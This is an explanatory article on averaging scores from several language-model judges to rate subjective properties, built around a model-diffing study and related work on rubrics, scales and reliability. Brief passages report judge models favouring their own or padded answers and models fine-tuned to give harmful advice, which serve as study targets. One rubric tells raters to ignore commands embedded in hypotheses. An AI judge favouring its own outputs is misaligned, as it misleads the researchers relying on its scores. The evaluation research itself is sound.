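# Averaging Scores from Several Language Models to Rate Interestingness and Abstraction

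## What it means for a model to rate a property with no right answer

An autorater, also called an LLM judge or a grader, is a large language model (LLM) that a researcher prompts to score an item. The item may be an essay, a chatbot's reply, a research idea or a one-line description of how two AI systems differ, and the score is usually a whole number on a short scale such as 1 to 5. Autoraters have become a standard tool because many of the things people want to know about a text require a reader's judgment, and human readers are slow and expensive.

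In an early experiment, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave several models and three English teachers the same material: a short instruction, a story fragment and a question, such as how enjoyable the fragment was on a scale of 1 to 5. The teachers picked a number from a list, while the models wrote free text from which a few simple rules extracted the number. Many prompts now also contain a rubric (written definitions of the property and of each score), and some contain calibration examples, which are items shown with their intended scores.

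Even then, a model was much cheaper and faster than teachers. One teacher cost US$140 for 200 stories, while the best model that Chiang and Lee could query automatically cost less than US$5. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while the model took a few hours. The teachers also said they needed time to settle on a standard as they read, whereas a model that receives one story per call rates each story without seeing the others. Another laboratory can also rerun the same model with the same settings, at least until the company that owns it changes or withdraws it.

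Anyone can check that 28 + 13 is 41, so it hardly matters who grades the answer. There is no answer key for how interesting the problem is, but some ratings are still worse than others. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how interesting "What is 28 + 13?" is as a maths problem, on a scale of 0 to 100, and threw out the ratings of anyone who gave it more than 90. Many problems fall between plainly dull and plainly fascinating, where sensible people differ and no further fact settles the matter.

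Abstraction, or how high-level a description is, has the same problem to a lesser degree. "Uses more semicolons" is a concrete description of a writer's habits, and "is wary of strong claims" is an abstract one. "Writes short paragraphs" falls in between, and two careful readers could easily rate it a point apart. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) calls both interestingness and abstraction "inherently subjective" and averages three models' scores for each.

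Social scientists have spent decades measuring properties such as ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and which have no agreed correct scores to check against. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should follow social scientists in separating two tasks. The first is to narrow a word's loose cluster of meanings to an explicit definition. The second is to build the instrument that produces the numbers, which here means the rubric, the raters and the rule for combining their scores. Researchers who skip the first task still choose a definition through the wording of their prompt, where few people will notice it.

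### What the score is aiming at

A score can have a target even without an answer key. The target could be the average opinion of a stated group of people, the judgement of a named expert, or whatever the rubric defines. The researcher's choice of target changes what counts as an accurate score.

Suppose an autorater gives a 3 out of 5 to the finding that a new chatbot uses more tables than its predecessor. A group of software engineers rates the finding 2.8 on average, but one engineer, whose program breaks when its input contains a table, gives it a 5. The rubric assigns a 2 to differences in formatting. The autorater's error depends on which of these is used as the standard. Its score is 0.2 points above the group's average, two points below the engineer's rating, and one point above the rubric's.

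Mishra and colleagues compared models' ratings with the average ratings of groups of people. In one of their studies, 63 people with college maths experience, recruited online, rated competition problems, and the researchers compared each problem's average human rating with the average from each of 12 models. They report R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. To measure how well people predict other people, the researchers split the human raters into halves and compared the halves, which gave an R² of 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.87. The best models were therefore about as close to the human average as the data could show.

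Using a group's average rating as the target has its own problems. Someone has to choose the group, and Mishra and colleagues leave open which humans a model should match and at what level of mathematical experience. An average also doesn't show how much people's ratings varied. Most of the 12 models reproduced that variation poorly, including several whose averages tracked the human averages well.

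Predicting what a particular expert will find interesting is harder. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, sent 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society up to 48 AI-generated project ideas each, tailored to the recipient's own papers. They defined an interesting proposal as one that attracts enough curiosity to deserve further thought, which is different from being important or feasible. The most common of the leaders' 4,451 ratings was 1 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of ideas and predict which one each scientist would prefer. Given a random idea rated 4 or 5 and a random idea rated lower, the resulting ranking put the better-liked one first about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak signal, but it's hard to say how weak. Each idea was rated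 once by one person, so nobody knows how well the scientists could have predicted their own ratings a month later.

With the rubric target, by contrast, disagreement counts as a fault. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how instructions affect agreement among human raters. Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached a kappa of 0.20. The group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The third group was asked the same question as the guideline group but given only a short definition of hate speech, and it reached 0.15, no better than the group that went by personal feeling.

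A thin rubric is close to no rubric, because people fill the gaps with their own views. Findings about hate speech may not carry over to interestingness, and a model may fill gaps differently from a person, but the problem remains when the rater is a model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for grading political bias, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that different political traditions understand differently. A model can apply one reading of such a term very consistently even if nobody chose that reading.

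Many methods for checking autoraters assume that a right answer exists. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, offers a way to correct a reported accuracy for the judge's known error rates, but explicitly assumes that human disagreement is "absent or resolved by a predefined protocol". That is reasonable when the judge is deciding whether an answer is correct, but human disagreement is the hard part of rating interestingness.

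Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, assume that an item can have several defensible ratings. When human raters disagree, some may have read the task differently, some may have lost concentration, and others may have thought two answers reasonable and picked one because the form allowed only one. Evaluators usually reduce these ratings to a single "gold" label per item and choose the model that matches it most often. In a test with five commercial models rating the toxicity of online comments, that practice selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers.

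### Bias, noise, reliability and validity

Suppose a researcher has chosen a target, such as the average opinion of a specified group, and has two raters score five findings from 1 to 10. The numbers are made up.

| Finding | Target | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Rater 1 scores every finding two points too high. An error that repeats is a bias, and a general tendency to score everything high or low is called leniency. Rater 2 also scores every finding wrong, but its errors cancel out, so its average is exactly right and it has no leniency.

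The table doesn't show whether Rater 2's misses are noise or item-specific bias. Noise is error that changes from one scoring to the next, while item-specific bias is a repeatable tendency to over- or under-score particular items. Resampling, which means having the same model score the same item several times, would distinguish the two. The misses would be noise if Rater 2 missed in different places when it scored the findings again, and bias if it returned the same five numbers.

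Four statistics turn up again and again in this field:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignores any constant gap between them. Against the target, Rater 1 gets 1.0 and Rater 2 gets 0.66.
- Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the items counts. Rater 1 gets 1.0 and Rater 2 gets 0.6.
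- Mean absolute error is the average distance between a score and its target, in points on the scale. It is 2.0 for Rater 1 and 1.6 for Rater 2.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce, so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and a negative value is worse than chance. Between these two raters it is 0.42.

Rater 1 has the higher correlations, and Rater 2 has the lower mean absolute error. Rater 1, whose ranking is perfect, is therefore better for picking out the most interesting findings, while Rater 2 is better for reporting how interesting the findings are on average. A difference in leniency between raters lowers alpha but not correlation. Subtracting two points from each of Rater 1's scores raises alpha between the raters to 0.69 and leaves the correlations unchanged.

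The same split shows up in real ratings. Chiang and Lee's three teachers had an alpha of 0.33 on the grammar of human-written stories and only 0.05 on the stories' relevance to their prompts. Yet the teachers' rankings matched much better on relevance than on grammar. They may have broadly agreed about which stories were more relevant but disagreed about how many points to give them. For enjoyability, alpha was 0.08 on the human-written stories and −0.21 on stories by GPT-2, an early language model.

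Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings agree. A single model can rate the same item differently each time because it picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), several judge models scored each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the score that the same model gave most often.

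Validity is how well ratings measure the intended property, and a rater can be perfectly reliable without being valid. A model that actually scored length, for example, would give nearly the same rating each time it saw the same text. Mishra and colleagues had people and models rate how difficult and how interesting each problem was. In people, R² between the two ratings averaged 0.47. In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, it was 0.9 or more. Part of that gap may come from noise in individual people's ratings, which lowers any correlation. But it looks as if these models' interestingness ratings largely measured difficulty.

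### From one judge to a panel

The single autorater became popular in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three ways to use one: it can choose between two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human experts, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 chatbot questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and the experts preferred the same answer 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, a result that did much to win acceptance for the method.

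Zheng and colleagues also documented several ways that judge models err. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 24%. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred an answer padded with repetition in 91% of trials, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Some judges seemed to favor their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure. They also warned that absolute scores would probably shift if one judge model replaced another.

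If each judge has its own quirks, an obvious remedy is to use several. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel, a fixed set of models from different developers that each score the same items. Its panel had three small, cheap models: Command R from Cohere, Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each model scored the items independently. The paper combined right-or-wrong verdicts by majority vote and scores from 1 to 5 by averaging.

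The panel judged answers to questions that need one search for evidence, questions that need several, and a hard subset of prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots. On one set of single-search questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. On the Arena prompts, the panel's ranking of chatbots had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

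The panel's lead was not always so large. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on those same questions to 0.73, and on another question set Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to. More importantly, both question-answering settings came with reference answers, so the judges were mostly checking whether two answers matched. Only the Arena test resembled a subjective rating, and its target was a crowd's ranking of whole chatbots, which is much coarser than a score for a single item. Later work has qualified the result further by finding that models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

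## The three-model procedure, step by step

Kempf and colleagues built their panel to help compare two tools for model diffing, which means finding how one AI model's behavior differs from another's. Researchers had no agreed way to judge which tool did this better.

The name comes from software. When programmers update a program of a million lines, a "diff" tool shows the 50 lines that changed, so a reviewer can skip the rest. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) uses that example to argue for checking new AI models the same way, since the usual tests only catch problems somebody has already thought of. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research papers from Anthropic, traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018.

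Unlike a software diff, which is exact, a diff of two chatbots is usually a list of English sentences, such as "Model A uses more tables", and much of the list may be useless. Anthropic warns that a single run of its tool for comparing the internals of two models can find thousands of differences, of which only a small fraction may point to a real risk. Kempf and colleagues used autoraters to help decide which differences deserve a researcher's time.

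### Where the hypotheses come from

Kempf and colleagues call each sentence in the list a hypothesis. They looked for hypotheses about three pairs of models:

- a version of Alibaba's Qwen that gives harmful advice as a result of extra training, and the Qwen model it came from
- a version of Google's Gemma that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman, and the original Gemma
- the preview and stable releases of one of Google's Gemini models

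They sent both models in each pair the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and kept one response per prompt from each model.

The first tool relies on LLMs throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, reads each prompt with its two responses and lists the differences between them. A clustering program groups similar differences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarizes each group in one sentence. The tool drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. The approach derives from a system in *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024).

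The second tool comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that splits another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one recognizable concept, such as dogs. The tool runs all the responses through a single "reader" model and looks for features that are active more often on one chatbot's responses than on the other's. Gemini 2.5 Flash then describes those features. Kempf and colleagues also had Gemini rephrase the SAE tool's hypotheses in the same format as the LLM tool's, so that raters would not react to differences in style.

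Jiang and colleagues had measured a hypothesis by how much more often an LLM judge found the behavior in one model's responses than in the other's. By that measure their tool found bigger differences than LLM-based methods did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues objected that the measure mixes two things. One is frequency, the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behavior more in one response than in the other. The other is accuracy, the share of those cases in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names. Their version of the older measure works out as

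frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A hypothesis scores 0.1 if it applies to 10% of prompts and always predicts the right model (0.1 × 1), but also if it applies to every prompt and predicts the right model 55% of the time (1 × 0.1), which is barely better than a coin toss.

Separating frequency from accuracy fixes that problem, but neither number measures how much a finding matters. The LLM tool found that the altered Qwen gives harmful advice (frequency 3.4%, accuracy 100%) and writes shorter responses (frequency 82.6%, accuracy 94.2%). The combined measure is about 3 percentage points for the harmful advice and 73 for the shorter responses, but most people who run a chatbot would want to hear about the harmful advice first.

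Dunlap and colleagues had measured importance by testing whether a set of differences could predict which of two responses people preferred. In conversations with Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the differences predicted the preferred response 61% of the time. But this method requires data on people's preferences, and a safety team may care about a difference that has no effect on which answer users like. Kempf and colleagues instead had models rate interestingness directly.

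Jiang and colleagues had noticed that SAE hypotheses tended to be fine-grained, such as "asking clarifying question", while LLM-based ones described broader qualities, such as "flawed reasoning". They had not measured this difference, so Kempf and colleagues scored abstraction to quantify it.

### One hypothesis, three raters

One hypothesis is that the altered Qwen "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". To score how interesting it is, Kempf and colleagues show it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok-4. They use three models to dilute the biases of any one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the hypotheses, so no rater scores text from its own model family. This is useful, though the paper does not give it as a reason for the choice.

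Each rater receives one hypothesis at a time, while the judge that checks frequency and accuracy receives up to ten. Rating each hypothesis separately keeps it from seeming more interesting because it appears next to a dull one. It also prevents raters from detecting when two hypotheses describe the same behavior.

The raters' instructions define interestingness as how valuable and worthy of attention the difference would be to a practitioner or researcher if someone confirmed it. A rater must therefore assume that the hypothesis is true, because the judge measures accuracy separately. It must give no credit for confident or lengthy writing, and must ignore any commands that happen to appear inside the hypothesis. It should mark down anything vague, untestable or obvious, and anything purely stylistic unless the style clearly has consequences. Five criteria push a score up:

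- Impact: the difference would affect safety, reliability, capability, the product or scientific understanding.
- Novelty: the difference is surprising, and goes beyond one model being better or worse at something.
- Specificity and testability: the hypothesis gives clear conditions and a clear prediction.
- Breadth with precision: it covers a meaningful share of prompts without becoming impossible to refute.
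- Actionability: it suggests a concrete next step, such as a targeted test or a fix.

On the scale, 1 means trivial or obvious, 2 somewhat boring or too generic, 3 moderately interesting and 4 very interesting. A 5 requires high impact, a non-obvious finding and a crisp, actionable statement. The harmful-advice hypothesis does well on impact, but it omits when the bad advice appears, and "this model gives bad advice" is close to the kind of better-or-worse claim that counts for less under the novelty criterion. A rater who follows the rubric could reasonably give it a 3.

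The raters also receive several calibration examples for each of the intended scores 1, 3 and 5, but none for 2 or 4. They also receive instructions to match the strictness of these examples.

Each rater then returns an overall score from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, a short rationale, and sub-scores for impact, novelty, specificity and actionability. Breadth is the only criterion without a sub-score. No formula connects the sub-scores to the overall score, and only the overall scores go into the average. The overall score comes first in the output, so a rater that has not reasoned beforehand picks it before writing any justification.

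For the harmful-advice hypothesis, that average was 2.67. Three whole-number scores from 1 to 5 have only 13 possible averages (1, 1.33, 1.67, 2 and so on up to 5). All 36 scores in the paper's tables of example hypotheses are among these values, as expected if each model scored each hypothesis once.

A published average of 2.67 means that the three scores add up to 8. They could be 2, 3 and 3, which is close to a consensus, or 1, 2 and 5, where one model rated the hypothesis trivial and another rated it extremely interesting. The only other possibilities are 2, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4, which lie in between.

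The ratings depend heavily on the definition that the raters receive. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a follow-up that cites Kempf and colleagues, describes an agent that writes its own prompts to find differences between two models. The agent is told to look for findings that are "interesting", meaning novel or surprising and valuable to researchers, and "appropriately abstract", but nobody scores either property. Instead, after 50 runs per pair of models, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone picked the three most interesting findings. For one pair of Gemini models, its top three included the fact that the older model ends every response with an empty new line. This is surprising, especially because the model did it even when told not to. Under the rubric of Kempf and colleagues, the finding might well lose points as a matter of style, unless the extra line caused errors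 in users' software.

### The abstraction rubric and its two rules

The same three models score abstraction, with a separate set of instructions. Kempf and colleagues warn the raters that a low score is not a criticism. Raters again assume that the hypothesis is true and give a whole number from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the hypothesis is about |
|---|---|
| 1 | Particular words, punctuation marks or tiny formatting details |
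| 2 | Word choice and short phrases |
| 3 | The structure of sentences, paragraphs or the layout of a response |
| 4 | The strategy of a whole response |
| 5 | Broad tendencies, such as how a model handles uncertainty or treats its users |

Raters also give sub-scores for scope (from one word to a whole style of interaction), generality (from one narrow trigger to most conversations) and conceptual depth (from surface formatting to reasoning).

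The rubric works well on a simple case. Both tools found that the preview version of Gemini used more tables than the stable version. The LLM tool's hypothesis was that the preview model uses tables to organize information, and it scored 3.0 for abstraction. The SAE tool's hypothesis described the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a Markdown table, and it scored 1.33. The scores should differ even though the behavior is the same, because abstraction is a property of the description.

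Hypotheses that mix levels are harder to score. One rule in the instructions is that the overall score should reflect the highest conceptual level at which the hypothesis meaningfully operates. Another is that a mixed hypothesis should get the score of its dominant aspect. The example in the instructions is a model that uses bullet points and also has a cautious attitude to knowledge. The cautious attitude makes this a 4 or 5 under the first rule, but a rater who decides that the bullet points dominate will score it much lower under the second.

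This ambiguity mainly affects one of the two tools, the SAE, whose hypotheses often combine a large behavior with a small linguistic detail. One hypothesis was that the altered Qwen uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Encouraging harm belongs near the top of the scale and connecting words near the bottom. The hypothesis averaged 3.33, or 10 points across the three models. The scores could have been 2, 4 and 4 if the models followed different rules, or 3, 3 and 4 if they all compromised.

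In doubtful cases, the instructions suggest asking, "What unit of text would I need to examine to verify this hypothesis?" A single word or character points to a score of 1 or 2, a sentence to a 3, and a full response to a 4 or 5. This test measures how much text a pattern covers, which is not quite the same as how deep the idea is. Response length is a shallow property, but checking it requires the whole response, and the hypothesis that the altered Qwen writes shorter responses scored 4.0. The hypothesis that the altered Gemma makes up information received the same score. A high abstraction score can therefore mean that a hypothesis concerns a model's reasoning or attitudes, or just that the pattern runs through the whole response.

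### The same behavior in different words

Interestingness should depend less on phrasing than abstraction does, because the rubric defines it by the value of the difference itself. In several of the paper's examples, both tools described the same behavior, each in its own words. The descriptions here are shortened.

| Models | Tool | What the hypothesis describes | Interestingness | Abstraction |
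|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | LLM | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Harmful or unorthodox advice, often in the form of an oversimplified or overconfident solution | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | More connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Gemma | LLM | Repetitive content | 2.67 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | SAE | Repetitive or nonsensical text, as a sign that coherent language is breaking down | 3.33 | 4.0 |
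| Gemma | LLM | Much shorter responses with little detail | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | SAE | Shorter answers, followed directly by the marker that ends a text | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Gemini | LLM | Tables that organize information | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | The characters that make up a table | 1.0 | 1.33 |

The plain statement about harmful advice got 8 points in total from the three raters, while the version about overconfident solutions got 13. The three scores that add up to 13 must be either 4, 4 and 5 or 3, 5 and 5, so every rater gave that version at least a 3. Kempf and colleagues suggest that raters may find harmful advice more interesting when a hypothesis frames it as a shortcut or a simplified solution.

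One argument for the higher score is that the longer hypothesis is more novel and specific, because it describes how the bad advice comes across and so gives a researcher something to look for. A developer who knows that the model presents bad ideas as easy answers can write a better test than one who knows only that some advice is bad.

The 4.33 for connecting words is harder to defend. Nobody would expect "as" and "or" to have much to do with whether a model encourages harm, and the detail looks like a by-product of how SAE features work. But raters have to assume that the hypothesis is true, and it would be startling if it were. Because the criterion rewards surprise, this assumption can raise the scores of implausible claims. The separate accuracy check may not catch them either. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 91.1%, but the harmful content alone could account for that.

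The other rows show smaller effects. The two hypotheses about repetition differ by 0.67 points, and the two about short answers differ by 0.33, which can result from a one-point change in a single rater's score. Every rater gave both hypotheses about tables a 1. Wording can also matter within one tool. The LLM tool found that the altered Qwen and the altered Gemma both make things up. The Gemma hypothesis, which adds that the false information is often detailed and confident, scored 4.0, while the Qwen hypothesis scored 3.33.

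These comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording, because the paired hypotheses also differ in content and the paper shows only a few chosen examples from each tool. A controlled test would have the panel score several rewordings of one hypothesis that all make the same claim. Even so, the scores for two accounts of harmful advice differ by 1.67 points, more than three times the largest difference in mean interestingness that the paper reports between the tools.

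### What the averages showed

The panel rated most hypotheses as fairly dull, with mean interestingness between 1.8 and 2.7 for both tools on all three pairs of models. On the Qwen pair, the SAE tool averaged 2.71 and the LLM tool 2.24, while the tools scored about the same on the other two pairs. Because the calibration examples set the standard, the low means could reflect either dull hypotheses or strict raters.

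The tools differed much more in abstraction. The LLM tool's means ranged from 3.8 to 4.3, with little spread. The SAE tool's means ranged from 2.4 to 3.5, with more spread, because it produced both tiny textual details and broad behaviors. The gap was widest on Gemma, where the means were 4.17 for the LLM tool and 2.71 for the SAE tool.

Kempf and colleagues concluded from these scores, together with frequency and accuracy, that their improved LLM-based tool performs about as well as the SAE tool and usually produces more abstract hypotheses. They think a hypothesis should be as abstract as it can be while remaining precise enough to test, and that the best level of abstraction depends on what the user is looking for.

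The abstraction result is more robust than the interestingness result because a single rater could not have produced it alone. The panel's gap between the mean scores for the LLM tool and the SAE tool is the average of the three raters' gaps. On Gemma, the panel's abstraction gap was 1.46, so the raters' gaps add up to about 4.4. No rater's gap can exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at least two raters must have scored the LLM tool's hypotheses as more abstract. On Qwen, the interestingness gap was 0.47, which requires a total of only 1.4. One rater that favored the SAE tool's phrasing could have produced that entire gap while the other two scored the two tools equally.

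Although a single odd rater has been ruled out, all three models could be making the same mistake, such as treating any pattern that covers a whole response as abstract. The gap in abstraction at least fits what Jiang and colleagues had seen when they read such hypotheses themselves.

The paper's error bars are 95% confidence intervals over hypotheses, so they show how far a tool's mean might move if the tool had produced a different set of hypotheses. They don't account for uncertainty about the raters. For example, if a tool has 15 hypotheses whose averaged scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval extends about 0.44 points either side of the mean. Replacing one of the three raters with a model that scores every hypothesis a full point higher would raise the mean by 0.33, but the interval would stay the same width.

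A lenient rater of that kind would raise both tools' scores equally, which would not affect the comparison, but a rater that prefers one tool's style would bias it. The error bars would not widen to reflect that bias either.

### What the paper leaves out

Kempf and colleagues did not collect human ratings of interestingness or abstraction. The rubric defines interestingness by a hypothesis's value to a practitioner or researcher, but it is unknown whether one would also rate harmful advice at 2.67.

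The paper also doesn't report the three models' separate scores or any measure of agreement between them. If three raters agree, their average is a whole number, so an average ending in .33 or .67 shows that they disagreed. Of the 18 example hypotheses in the paper's tables, 12 have such an average for interestingness and 7 for abstraction. Unanimity is certain only for four interestingness scores of 1.0 and three abstraction scores of 5.0, which are the ends of the scale. A one-point disagreement on a five-point scale would not be unusual, but the averages are also consistent with much larger disagreements, and a reader cannot tell which hypotheses produced them.

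Earlier work in this area had also reported agreement between judges. Dunlap and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, decide which of two responses was friendlier, more formal and so on, and averaged their verdicts. They calculated the two judges' kappa for each trait and dropped any trait below 0.2. This threshold is low, but it removes traits on which the judges barely agree. They also compared their system's findings with a list of ten differences between human and ChatGPT answers, drawn from an earlier study with 200 human annotators. The system found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it sticks more strictly to the question than people do.

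The paper also omits the calibration examples, whose strictness the raters have to match, though it prints both sets of instructions in full. Anyone who reruns the panel with new examples could get a different mean even if neither tool had changed.

### When one judge contradicts itself

The paper does examine one unreliable judge closely, in an appendix about the version of Gemma that assumes its user is a woman. Neither tool had detected this assumption, and Kempf and colleagues wanted to know why. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to elicit the assumption. Only 57 prompts scored 4 or higher. The researchers collected 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the altered and the original Gemma, and had an LLM judge decide whether each response assumed a female user.

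Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, each found the assumption in fewer than 7% of responses from either model, with no significant difference between the models. The judges disagreed about which model made the assumption more often on English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also classified similar responses inconsistently. One prompt asked for a guidebook article on what to pack for Morocco, and two of the responses advised modest clothing that covers the shoulders and knees, "especially for women". The judge classified the first response as assuming a female user because the phrase suggested that the user might be a woman, but classified the second as neutral because the phrase was a cultural consideration.

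Kempf and colleagues call the distinction arbitrary. They do not report repeated verdicts on the same two responses, so the distinction could come from noise or from item-specific bias. Taking the majority of several verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash would reduce noise, but only a different judge could correct item-specific bias.

They concluded that the assumption shows up too rarely on WildChat prompts for either tool to find. Google DeepMind later tried its agent on the same altered Gemma. The agent could ask any question, but it also missed the assumption, though it found other differences that held up in spot checks. The DeepMind team attributes the miss to the altered model's training, which had changed its behavior in several more obvious ways.

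Gemini 2.5 Flash, the inconsistent judge, also checks every hypothesis in the main comparison. Three models from three companies rate interestingness and abstraction, but frequency and accuracy depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

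## How the rubric and the scale shape the scores

The panel's three models receive the same instructions, so a flaw in the instructions affects all three. The researcher decides how many scores to ask for, which numbers to allow and how to phrase the request. Each choice can change the scores before averaging.

A language model produces a score the way it produces any other text, by assigning a probability to each possible next word or number. Given a rubric and a finding, it might assign 30% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 10% to a 5. The software then draws one of these at random or picks the most likely one. The rubric's definition affects the score only by shifting those probabilities. Everything else in the prompt shifts them too, including details the researcher thought irrelevant.

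### One score or many

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a forum post, proposes replacing a single overall score with the average of scores on many criteria. A model writes one or two dozen criteria, the researcher keeps that list fixed, and the model scores each item from 1 to 10 on every criterion, ideally in separate calls. The item's grade is the average of these scores. If each criterion's score varies independently by about a point from call to call, the average of 16 criteria varies by about a quarter of a point.

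The post points out that grades will be consistent even if the criteria are fairly arbitrary. Consistent grades are not necessarily accurate, however. A grader that always scores a poem on its first line and rhythm will give steady scores, whether or not those make the poem good.

The variations may not be independent either. Raters often let a general impression influence every sub-score, which psychologists call halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied models that graded Brazilian practice essays on five official competencies, and measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores beyond what the essays' real quality would explain. When six cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Trained human raters show halo too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that models show more of it.

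Scoring criteria separately also lets researchers measure agreement on each one and find out which are unreliable, according to *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading.

Scoring criteria separately doesn't necessarily bring the final grade closer to an expert's. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared a single rubric, which produces one score in one call, with four more elaborate methods. They tested five models on four sets of material that experts had already graded. In the method closest to the forum proposal, a model split the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program fitted a weight to each.

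On 235 school essays graded from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' grades by about 0.6 points on average with the single rubric and 0.8 with the split one. GPT-4.1's error was almost the same with both. On chatbots' responses to harmful requests, all five models were less accurate with the split rubric, and GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% of the scale to more than 23%. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail increased the errors on those responses further, to above 43% for every model.

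A simpler kind of splitting, in which each call checks one item on a checklist, sometimes helped. On a set of 48 biology questions, where each answer had its own checklist, this cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12% to 14%, which could be chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once and larger ones don't.

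These results don't refute the forum proposal, which is a claim about consistency rather than accuracy. Dev and colleagues ran each method once, with the temperature at zero, so they didn't test consistency. They also fitted the weights to 85 examples that other models had written, and they suspect that the weights suited those examples better than real responses. A plain average might have done better.

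Averaging sub-scores is also a problem when rating interestingness. Suppose a finding gets 5 for impact, specificity and actionability but 1 for novelty, because everybody already knows it. The average is 4, although anything obvious should get a 1 under the rubric of Kempf and colleagues. They avoid this by averaging only the overall scores. But their sub-scores come from the same call as the overall score, so the sub-scores may mostly repeat it.

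### Which numbers to allow

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested the effect of changing only the scale. They had Grok 4.1 write short sentences, then recruited people to rate 501 of them for sentiment (from very negative to very positive) and 521 for toxicity, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten people rated each sentence in the sentiment set, and 15 rated each one in the toxicity set.

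Ten models then rated the same sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined each model with three prompts of increasing detail and four scales, for 120 judge designs per property. They converted all the scores to the 1–7 range and compared them with the human averages. In this table, bias is how far a design over- or under-rates the sentences on average, and error is the average distance between its score for a sentence and the human average.

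| Scale | Sentiment bias | Toxicity bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Most of these biases are small, but changing the scale alone moved one toxicity judge's average score by 0.93 points, about 15% of the range. Most of the problem comes from the scale from −3 to 3, and without it the largest shift is 0.29.

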